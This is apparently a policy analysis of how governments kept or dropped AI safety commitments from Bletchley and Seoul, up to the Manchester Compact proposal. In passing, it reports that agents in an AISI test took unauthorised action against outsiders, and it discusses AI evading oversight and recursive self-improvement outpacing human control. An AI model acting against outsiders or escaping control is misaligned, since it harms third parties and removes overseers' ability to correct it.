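By December 2026, governments had at least partly kept most of the promises they made at Bletchley and Seoul, but most of those promises were easy to keep. They dropped a more demanding plan to propose shared risk thresholds.

### Shared risk thresholds

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries and the EU hoped to develop proposals on when a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to do this before the French summit, almost nine months later. According to the UK Government, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, promised that Britain would "continue to play the leading role" in these conversations.

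Some industries already work with thresholds of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that a similar figure is hard to calculate for frontier AI because the systems keep changing, there is little data on past accidents, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in many ways. Some experts replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

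The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did much of the visible work after Seoul. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which ran until October 2024, asked whether computing power was a suitable measure of risk and what requirements should apply to a system that crossed a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements on the subject. Most thought that outsiders should be able to check whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce it, and that neither companies nor governments should set it alone. They disagreed about how many levels there should be and how to justify any particular one, and some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all.

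The experts discussed the early results in November 2024, at a meeting that the OECD (2025) summarised. Some pointed out that measuring a model's risk is a scientific task, whereas deciding how much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. The ministers at Seoul had planned to do both. A survey could help measure risk, but the governments would still have had to decide how much to tolerate.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, the OECD and AISI held a two-hour official side event near Paris on thresholds. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers including Jade Leung of AISI, an official from the EU's AI Office, staff from Google DeepMind and Meta, and a nuclear safety specialist. Afterwards the organisers invited more research on basic questions, such as how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. Neither their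 account of the session nor the Paris statement that leaders signed four days later mentions a proposal from any government.

Others did propose thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recommended in *AI risk thresholds* that governments start with rough thresholds, based on computing power and on abilities such as self-replication, and improve them over time. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) called for "good, not perfect" thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month as the summit. Their recommendations cover weapons, cyberattacks, deception and several other dangers.

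The technical difficulty explains why governments had no precise figures, but not why they published no rough proposal. They could have offered, as provisional thresholds, the two dangerous capabilities that ministers had already described at Seoul: helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. Governments may have exchanged drafts privately.

Work on risk thresholds continued after Paris, but researchers did more of it than governments. Schuett and colleagues published their survey in August 2025, six months after the ministers' target date. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues wrote in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind ministers had wanted.

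The EU has its own threshold in its AI Act, which places extra oversight on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Biden's executive order used a figure ten times higher, until Trump revoked the order. But the EU's threshold is not shared internationally, and the experts in the OECD survey widely agreed that computing power alone cannot show whether a model is unacceptably dangerous. It is fair to say that governments supported some preparatory work for the Seoul plan and then dropped it.

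The companies had promised to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds by the same deadline, and they did somewhat better. It helped that each could act without waiting for the others and that anyone could see which ones had published nothing. By November 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, but none of the three Chinese ones had, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Many companies acted late, since the number with such frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The thresholds vary widely. For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic chose a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no threshold, according to Jackson and colleagues.

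### The scientific report

At Seoul, ministers resolved to "work together to advance future evidence-based reports" on AI risk. Experts led by Yoshua Bengio delivered the first full International AI Safety Report in time for the Paris summit, then published two shorter updates later in 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026. The British government commissioned the report, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

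A government commits to very little by backing the International AI Safety Report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts kept full discretion over the content (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A country can therefore nominate a panel member without endorsing every finding.

The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although Britain, China and the EU did. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed this and said that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their name to the final version. The 2025 edition, written mostly while Biden was president, carried the US Commerce Department's name. The department has not explained the change.

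The American decision not to back the report is a clearer departure from Seoul than the refusal to sign in Paris. The United States had resolved to help advance future reports, and backing this one would have required almost nothing of it. Washington's complaints about the Paris statement don't explain the decision well, because the report assesses AI's risks and ways to reduce them and contains no diplomatic programme. American officials may have disliked particular findings, or wanted less to do with international projects in general, but the United States still signed a joint text, the New Delhi declaration, the same month.

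According to the text published by the UK Government, the leaders at Seoul also intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Governments have kept the promise to produce the report, although the United States dropped out. There is much less evidence that they have acted on it, and the organisers of the Paris summit gave it little attention.

### The network of institutes

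The leaders at Seoul set no deadline for their "shared ambition" to build an international network of safety institutes, but the network first met just six months later, in San Francisco in November 2024. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting. NIST, the American standards agency, announced a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, and the results of the network's first joint testing exercise.

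The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined even though it had not signed the leaders' texts at Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed them but have no seats separate from the EU's.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, talked mainly about public trust in AI, which the government considers vital to its adoption.

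The members have kept working under the new name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they listed their points of agreement in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Evaluators should also consider different languages, because a model's safeguards may work in one and fail in another. Members had not settled whether evaluators should always start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm.

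Later in 2026 the network, which still included the United States, met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference and completed its first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers choosing suitable benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform as well as it can. The Canadian institute also published advice on what evaluators should share, favouring openness except for details that would help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards.

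Governments have kept this promise, and the guide also goes some way towards the safety testing guidelines that ministers planned at Seoul. But the work has become more general. Most of the advice applies as much to testing a model's arithmetic as to testing whether it can help with a biological weapon. The leaders at Seoul also suggested monitoring safety incidents, but this does not appear in the network's public accounts of its work in 2025 and 2026. Still, governments need reliable measurements before they can agree on thresholds, and a technical programme may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

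### Testing models before release

At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU, but not China, made a separate testing plan with ten AI companies and company divisions. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards shared standards, and share results with other countries where the models would be deployed. Only Britain set a deadline, under which its AI Safety Institute (AISI) was to have its testing process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

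Britain met that target, since AISI was already testing models in 2024 before their release. AISI still depends on the companies' cooperation, but the Bletchley plan did not include any power to compel them.

The plan gave the greatest responsibility to the countries where companies develop the models, which in practice meant the United States. Eight of the ten companies and divisions that took part were American. The American institute took part in early tests, but it has little money for the job and its published work has shifted towards Chinese models. Unless it has done much more in private, the United States has only partly kept its promise.

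It is unclear how far the other nine participants have carried out the plan. Several have institutes that belong to the network, so they have at least invested in some expertise. The plan did not require governments to report which models they had tested. They were to share results only where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", so publishing no results would not prove that they had broken their promise.

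### Further summits

The Bletchley signatories promised to meet again in 2024, and did so in Seoul. Participants had wanted a summit every six months, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. The next summit came nearly nine months after Seoul, and the one after that a year later, but the summits have continued, and governments have announced hosts through 2028, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.

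Governments have therefore kept the promise to meet, though they had not promised to keep meeting about the same subject. A month before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, warned that the meetings depended heavily on each host and that later hosts might know less about frontier safety than Britain. They suggested several remedies:

- a separate track for the most capable AI systems, with a wider programme beside it
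- a small permanent staff working alongside each host's own team
- cooperation between the previous, current and next hosts
- meetings between summits, partly to check progress on earlier promises

A year later, the Oxford Martin School found that host countries still drove the summits' agendas and that the secretariat was still ad hoc. Regular progress meetings would have helped with the threshold plan in particular, because someone would have had to ask well before February 2025 which governments were drafting proposals.

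The United Nations now also hosts such discussions. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, open to all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Opening the meeting to every member state solves the problem of who gets invited, but that many governments would probably find it even harder to agree on detailed rules for frontier models than the governments at the summits did.

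### Why some promises lasted

| Promise | Deadline | Who did the work | Need for the next host's help | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals on shared risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit | OECD and AISI staff studied the subject; no government had the task of drafting | High, to get proposals onto the leaders' agenda | Dropped |
| Scientific report | First full edition before the Paris summit | Independent experts, with a secretariat in AISI | Low | Kept, without the United States in 2026 |
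| Network of institutes | None | The institutes, with Britain now coordinating | Low | Kept, with less emphasis on safety |
| Testing before release | AISI's process ready for models due in 2024 | National institutes | None | Kept by Britain, partly kept by the United States, unclear elsewhere |
| Further summits | One in 2024 | Each host in turn | Complete | Kept, on a different subject |

Deadlines made little difference to whether promises were kept. The scientific report and the threshold proposals were due at the same summit, but only the report appeared. Cost does not explain which promises were kept either. Testing is probably the most expensive item in the table, and Britain has repeatedly increased funding for it, while the United States declined to back a report that would have cost it almost nothing.

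Having an organisation with staff mattered more. The report, the network and the testing all had paid specialists working on them between summits, whoever the next host was. Thresholds also had capable people working on them, at AISI and the OECD, who could run surveys and hold panels but could not decide for 27 countries and the EU how much danger was too much. Ministers had reserved that decision for themselves but had assigned no minister to prepare it.

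The choice of host is a competing explanation, since France wanted to talk about other things and there might have been room for a draft at a summit in London or Seoul. But governments could have continued without a summit by asking the network of institutes to prepare proposals after Paris. In early 2026, the network's members still hadn't agreed whether evaluations should start from a risk model.

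The more likely reason is that thresholds would have put governments under pressure to act. Governments can publish a scientific report or test a model without saying what they will do about the results. Once they have agreed that a certain capability is too dangerous, the public will expect them to act when a company builds it, even if the agreement is not legally binding. That expectation would have been uncomfortable for any government that wanted to attract AI investment, as the American, British and French governments did by February 2025.

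The promises that lasted now rely heavily on Britain. Britain's AISI houses the report's secretariat and has done much of the known testing, and Britain coordinates the network. This has let the work continue as American support weakened, but cuts to AISI's budget would put all three at risk.

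## Which international commitments have Washington and London accepted or proposed since Paris?

The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the declaration of the next AI summit after Paris, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration contained even less about AI safety than the Paris statement, so neither government was returning to what it had endorsed at Bletchley. For the rest of the year, Washington mostly argued that each country should make its own AI policy, though it also opened talks with China. In Britain, a new prime minister proposed an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI.

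### The New Delhi declaration

India's AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026). Its New Delhi Declaration covers seven subjects: skills, access for people who have been left out, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, scientific research, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The signatories came closest to discussing safety under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where they wrote that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation, but did not name anything that AI systems should be secure against. In Paris, governments had at least tied the benefits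 of AI to "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity. In New Delhi they dropped all of this and did not mention the earlier summits.

The most useful item for safety is probably the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. It could help a country without its own testing institute examine a model. But no government promised to contribute tests for weapons or loss of control.

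The signatories were unusually careful about legal status. They attached the word "voluntary" to nearly every initiative, using it ten times, and added "non-binding" three times. They set no dates and only "took note" of most initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that an initiative exists without promising to join or pay for it.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
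|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Trust and Safety"; praise for Bletchley and Seoul | Security and trustworthiness; no mention of safety or earlier summits |
| Dangers named | Inequality; market concentration; risks to information integrity | None |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" AI; gender equality; linguistic diversity | Benefits for "all sections of society" |
| Environment | "Sustainable" AI; an observatory on energy use | "Energy efficient" AI; voluntary principles |
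| International governance | "International frameworks"; UN dialogue and scientific panel | "Respecting national sovereignty"; no mention of the UN |

### Why did Washington sign this one?

The change in wording is the simplest explanation. Journalists had reported American objections to the Paris language on inclusion, sustainability and multilateral governance, and the New Delhi signatories removed or softened all of it. They also left out misinformation and added a reference to national sovereignty. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a "revised" draft that its secretariat sent to member states on 10 February, nine days before governments adopted the final version, so the organisers were still revising the text shortly before the summit. The draft does not show who asked for the changes.

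Washington may also have signed to avoid snubbing India, the host, and might have accepted a worse text for that reason. But the United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration even though India co-chaired that summit.

Export interests are a third possible explanation, but they do not explain why the United States signed the India summit's text and refused the Paris one, since the signatories of both wanted wider access to AI. The White House's July 2025 action plan covered exporting American AI at length, and India is an enormous market. Nolan's headline credits the summit with a "$200 billion boost". The signatories in India wanted AI to spread widely and become more affordable, which suits a country that sells chips, computing power and models. But they also supported open-source applications and "locally relevant innovation", which suit its competitors at least as well.

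Goodwill and trade probably made signing more attractive, but only the change in wording addresses the Americans' reported complaints. If the new wording was the reason, Washington signed this time without changing its policy. In the same month it declined to back the International AI Safety Report, which is almost entirely about the risks missing from the declaration.

### Britain's signature is harder to explain

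Britain complained that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security. The New Delhi declaration is no better on either point. It does not discuss who should govern AI internationally, and its passage on security does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or hostile states. If those had been Britain's only reasons for refusing the Paris statement, it should have refused this one too.

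Britain has a partial defence. Downing Street had also said that the Paris text did not reflect Britain's position on "opportunity", and the New Delhi declaration is mostly about opportunity. The declaration's silence on governance is also easier to forgive because its drafters hardly tried to address the subject. Neither point addresses Britain's more specific complaint, which was about national security.

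Britain's signature makes its official explanation for refusing the Paris declaration less convincing as a complete account, because Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits. Two summits are a small sample, though, and Britain might have been reluctant to refuse a second declaration for reasons unrelated to Washington.

### Who else signed, and when

The number of signatories rose after the summit closed. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had signed, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. It may have counted the EU twice, because a list published with the declaration's text has 89 signatories in total: 87 countries,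 the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's undated page *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

The list of 89 includes 27 of the 29 Bletchley signatories, with Nigeria and Türkiye missing. Britain and the United States signed, as did Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which had not signed in Paris. China, Russia, Iran and Cuba signed too. Governments with so little else in common could sign the same text because it required almost nothing of them, so the larger number of signatories is weak evidence of a wider consensus on the dangers of AI.

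### Washington asks the G20 to leave AI policy to each country

In June 2026 the American government proposed a Declaration on AI Opportunity, whose title echoes the contrast Vance drew in Paris between AI opportunity and AI safety.

The United States also held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Britain and China. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official had said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. G20 ministers were meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that day and adopted a joint statement on 2 September.

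Washington got most of what it wanted at the G20 ministers' meeting it hosted in Chapel Hill. In their statement, the ministers asked each member to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over how it governs new technology. Washington had also asked for a ban on new oversight bodies, but the ministers did not agree to one, and they allowed for "engagement in international discussions".

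The ministers also agreed on guidelines, published separately as the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these guidelines, governments should fund basic research, help inventions reach the market, and apply their existing rules for particular sectors. For example, a medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicine, and a transport regulator with AI in vehicles. New rules should concentrate on "novel technology considerations that existing frameworks cannot address".

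This approach works well for an AI product with a known use, but much less well for a frontier model, because the most serious dangers are not confined to one sector and may appear before the developer sells the model. In most countries, no existing regulator is responsible for checking whether a model inside a laboratory can evade its operators. A government that wanted to regulate frontier AI could therefore argue that loss of control is the kind of novel problem the ministers had in mind, and the wording would support that argument.

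The ministers' statement uses the word "safety" once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data and make trade easier, which is far from the subject of the Bletchley summit. The ministers also affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can judge well whether a model is useful to them, but not whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the harm if it did would fall on other people.

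In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Lutnick called the result "a historic moment of unity". The British government also published the consensus statement, so Britain accepted the case for national AI policies only three weeks before its prime minister began promoting an international agreement. The two positions are compatible, since countries can agree on principles and carry them out through their own laws, but any government that dislikes Britain's proposal can quote the statement against it.

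The American position in Chapel Hill continued the one in Paris, but it is better documented. Reports of the American objection to multilateral governance in 2025 relied on unnamed people describing a negotiation. The preference for sovereignty now appears in a text that American officials helped to write and published themselves. These officials were more flexible about wording than the reports from Paris would suggest, and accepted a reference to "inclusive" development of technical standards.

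Trump has resisted safety rules at home. In May 2026 his administration was considering a vetting scheme for new models, The Star reported, and it has since relied on a voluntary accord with six companies. The accord may reduce the risk from those companies' models, but it is not a commitment to other governments.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States has been more willing to discuss AI with China directly than to accept rules from a larger group. After a summit with China in September 2026, it announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

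An incident channel could be valuable even if the two governments agree on nothing else. Suppose an AI agent running in one country breaks into a power company in the other. The victim's government has to decide quickly whether this was a deliberate attack by the other government, a crime, or the act of a system that escaped its operator's control, and a mistake could lead it to retaliate. This could happen, because agents in a routine AISI test took unauthorised action against outsiders earlier in 2026. But a channel only helps if the officials at the other end know what happened and are willing to admit it, and a government that had ordered the attack would have a strong reason to call it an accident.

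Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Accounts of the meeting differ in what they cover and how firm they are.

| Point | Who reported it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI and an incident channel (September) | The US government | An official announcement |
| Some "joint guardrails" are necessary (November) | Trump | A spoken claim without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (November) | China | China's account of the talks |
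| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (November) | Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary | A spoken claim, absent from the written statements released after the talks |

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported Trump's remark and the Chinese account, while Voice of America reported Bessent's claim in November. If Bessent was right, the two leaders went beyond the November 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that affirmation in its written account of the meeting. Bessent's version has no such support, so it is safer to treat it as one participant's description than as a commitment either country could hold the other to.

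The dialogue and the channel are new, and they partly reverse Vance's attitude in Paris, where he described China mainly as a country that steals and censors. They also revive the Bletchley idea that the two leading AI powers should discuss the dangers they share. The guardrails remain only a proposal because nobody has explained what they are.

Bilateral talks have an advantage because most of the companies building the most capable models are American or Chinese, and two governments can agree more easily than twenty. But everyone else has to live with whatever the two decide, or fail to decide, and cannot check whether either is keeping its commitments.

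### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Burnham said in September 2026, two months after taking office, that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. In November he made a much more alarming argument for the agreement.

The argument came from a four-page letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the prime minister on 29 November. He asked them to publish it the next day, when the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, was due to question him. The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with no human involvement.

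The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day, explains how this could happen. AI agents already write and run code for AI companies, repair their research systems and carry out experiments. In some projects they propose and test their own ideas, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. If more capable AI does more of the research, and that research produces more capable AI, progress can accelerate. Developers might then produce dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology, faster than anyone could measure them or develop safeguards. Each generation of AI would also have more influence over the next one. AISI wrote that nobody knows how far or how fast this will go, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

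De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that such self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

They were more definite about the limits of current safety methods. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, they wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that existing techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

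The claim about safety methods describes the present and doesn't depend on self-improvement happening. AISI is well placed to make it, having found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested by May 2026. The forecast is less secure. Part of the letter's evidence, as Faisal reports it, is that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That shows how heavily the company relies on AI, but not how much of the progress the agents caused or whether they could continue without the researchers.

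AISI is also part of the government whose proposal the letter supports, so outside experts have reason to check the forecast. But because the directors stated their uncertainty in the sentence that Burnham quoted to MPs, AISI's place in government gives little reason to dismiss the forecast.

Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, but said it was "not all doom". He also cited a recent cyberattack that had forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, and said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. According to The Straits Times, he said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The attack is a good argument for better cyber defences, but it involved people misusing AI, so it adds little to the case that AI might escape human control.

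### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for it on 30 November:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public are informed.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
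- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Much of Burnham's proposal repeats what governments said at earlier summits. At Bletchley they encouraged companies to be open about dangerous capabilities and backed evaluations, and at Seoul ministers warned about models that evade human oversight. Burnham's main additions are prompt incident reporting and a simple rule that humans must always retain control, though his emphasis on AI that builds itself is also new. The proposal returns Britain to the subject of Bletchley after two summit declarations that hardly touched it, in stronger language than anything governments signed in 2023.

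The rule about control could mean several things. A company might satisfy it by having an employee approve each new model before training begins, even if AI systems had done all the research and the employee understood very little of it. A stricter version would require people to understand the important changes from one generation to the next, or to be able to stop a model at any point. Stricter versions would slow companies down more and make it harder to find governments willing to sign.

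AISI's letter makes this difficulty worse, because if nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as intended, no developer can currently guarantee the first guardrail. Read literally, the guardrail would rule out the most capable systems until researchers found a solution, but if it is only an aspiration, companies could carry on much as before. Burnham has not said which he means, and governments could easily agree on the wording while disagreeing about what it requires.

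Independent checks are the most practical part of the proposed compact. AISI already tests models for several companies, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. He has also asked the companies to be transparent, and spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the committee hearing. For now the companies can decline, and the four guardrails include no penalty for a developer that refuses. They also include no risk threshold beyond which development should stop and no indication of whether the compact would be legally binding.

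Britain would host the summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). That is a year after the letter, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, so that governments have something to discuss. This is still only a proposal, but it has a better start than the Seoul plan for risk thresholds had, because an organisation with expert staff is due to write the first draft.

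### International principles before a British law

Burnham has given the international agreement priority over a British AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wants common safeguards first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill.

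There are reasonable arguments for this order. A company that dislikes British rules can release its models elsewhere first, or not release them in Britain at all. A model trained in California can also harm people in Manchester whatever British law requires. If Britain legislated alone and the G20 later agreed on something different, Parliament would have to start again. Ministers might also worry that a tough law would make it harder to present Britain as an honest broker to a sceptical American government.

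The arguments on the other side seem stronger. Britain needs no other country's consent to give AISI the right to test models sold in Britain, or to require their makers to report incidents. Both measures would put part of Burnham's compact into practice. A government that had adopted them could also show other G20 members how the rules worked and what they cost. And the wait could be very long, given how often ministers have postponed the bill.

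The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend cyber security rules to data centres and companies that manage IT for others. These duties fall on the organisations that attackers target, so a water company would have to report a serious attack that used AI, but the AI's developer would have no equivalent duty under the bill to report that its model had behaved dangerously.

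On domestic law, then, Burnham has continued the policy of Starmer's government, which had also wanted British legislation to fit a global approach.

### Can Britain get an agreement?

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China to take part. Most AI research happens in those two countries, so an agreement to keep humans in control of it would, without them, mainly bind countries that do little of the research.

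The United States is the harder of the two to predict. It opposes new oversight bodies, but a compact with independent checks needs someone to carry them out. Britain could try to answer this objection by using existing organisations. National institutes could test models to common standards, and the international network of institutes, which still includes the American one, could compare the results. Washington has already agreed in the G20 to "advance measurement science for AI", so British officials could present much of the work as a continuation of that commitment.

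China has signed all but one set of the AI summits' declarations, and its account of the Shenzhen talks, that AI should remain "always under human control", is very close to Burnham's core principle. Trump's remark about joint guardrails is broadly consistent with that principle. Both governments might sign a short statement on human control in 2027. They may be less willing to let foreign experts inspect their companies' research, because each suspects the other of stealing its technology and inspectors would learn a great deal about how the leading models work.

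The G20 has advantages as a forum, since its members include the United States, China, India and the EU, and Britain will control the agenda for a year. But it works by consensus, so one determined government can weaken or block a text. Lutnick, celebrating an agreement on innovation, called consensus there "no small feat". Several countries with an established interest in testing AI, such as Singapore and Kenya, are not members in their own right.

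Other countries could also begin without the two leading powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate, and recommends that Britain help them. Together they would have some bargaining power, because American companies want to sell to their citizens and build data centres on their land. They could agree to allow only models tested by an independent institute onto their markets. That might make products on sale safer, but it would not cover models that a company used only for its own research, which is the kind of use AISI's letter is largely about.

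The Miami summit will give an early indication of how much support Britain has. Leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December (Волков, 2026, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026*), so there were no results as of 5 December. On 4 December, negotiators still disagreed about some sections of the draft declaration, according to *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. That report covers the draft as a whole, so it is unclear whether AI was one of the points in dispute.

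Expectations for the meeting were low in any case. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said in July that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda during its presidency and saw Miami chiefly as a backdrop for another meeting between Trump and Xi. *Finale in Miami* (Brozus, 2026), a German think-tank analysis, called the presidency disruptive. A thin declaration would not necessarily be bad for Britain, which takes over the presidency afterwards and can set its own agenda. A sentence rejecting new international oversight of AI would be much worse, because Burnham would then have to persuade the leaders to reverse it within a year.

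## Did the earlier endorsements depend on political conditions?

A contingent endorsement lasts only while certain political conditions hold, such as a party staying in office or an ally approving. Every endorsement depends on some conditions, so it matters which ones. If Britain and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration because frontier AI seemed dangerous, they should have become keener on such texts as the models improved. Their signatures are a much poorer guide to what either will do next if they signed because of who was in office or what an ally wanted.

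### Four explanations

At least four explanations for the changes since 2023 are plausible, and they lead to different expectations.

- A new government dropped its predecessor's position. Signatures should then change soon after a change of government, and a leader who stays in office should keep signing.
- The text changed and the government's position did not. The same government should then sign some texts and refuse others, and its successor should still sign a text that resembles the old one.
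- An ally's stance changed the price of signing. A government should then sign when its ally signs and refuse when its ally refuses, without caring much about the wording.
- The perceived danger or the economic stakes changed. Governments of different parties should then move in the same direction at about the same time.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, argue that new leaders may change foreign policy when they represent different parts of society from their predecessors, but that democracies tend to be more consistent. The study covers changes of leader around the world from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. One reason for the consistency is that democratic policymaking rules limit what a new leader can change. Those rules hardly apply to political declarations, so summit texts should be among the first things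 to change when a new party takes office.

### Why governments choose agreements that bind nobody

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. Governments make a treaty more credible by staking their national reputation on keeping it. An informal agreement has a more ambiguous status, and Lipson thinks this ambiguity makes it useful. Governments can conclude one quickly, without a fight over ratification, and can easily change or drop it later.

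*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes "hard" law as precise, legally binding and backed by a third party, such as a court, with the authority to apply it. Governments can soften an agreement to varying degrees on any of these points, and often prefer to. The Bletchley Declaration is soft on all three. At Seoul, ministers were more precise about dangerous capabilities, but they did not make their commitments binding or give a third party the authority to apply them.

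A government may also sign an agreement because it already intends to do what the agreement requires. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She finds no more mistakes at their concerts than at those in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

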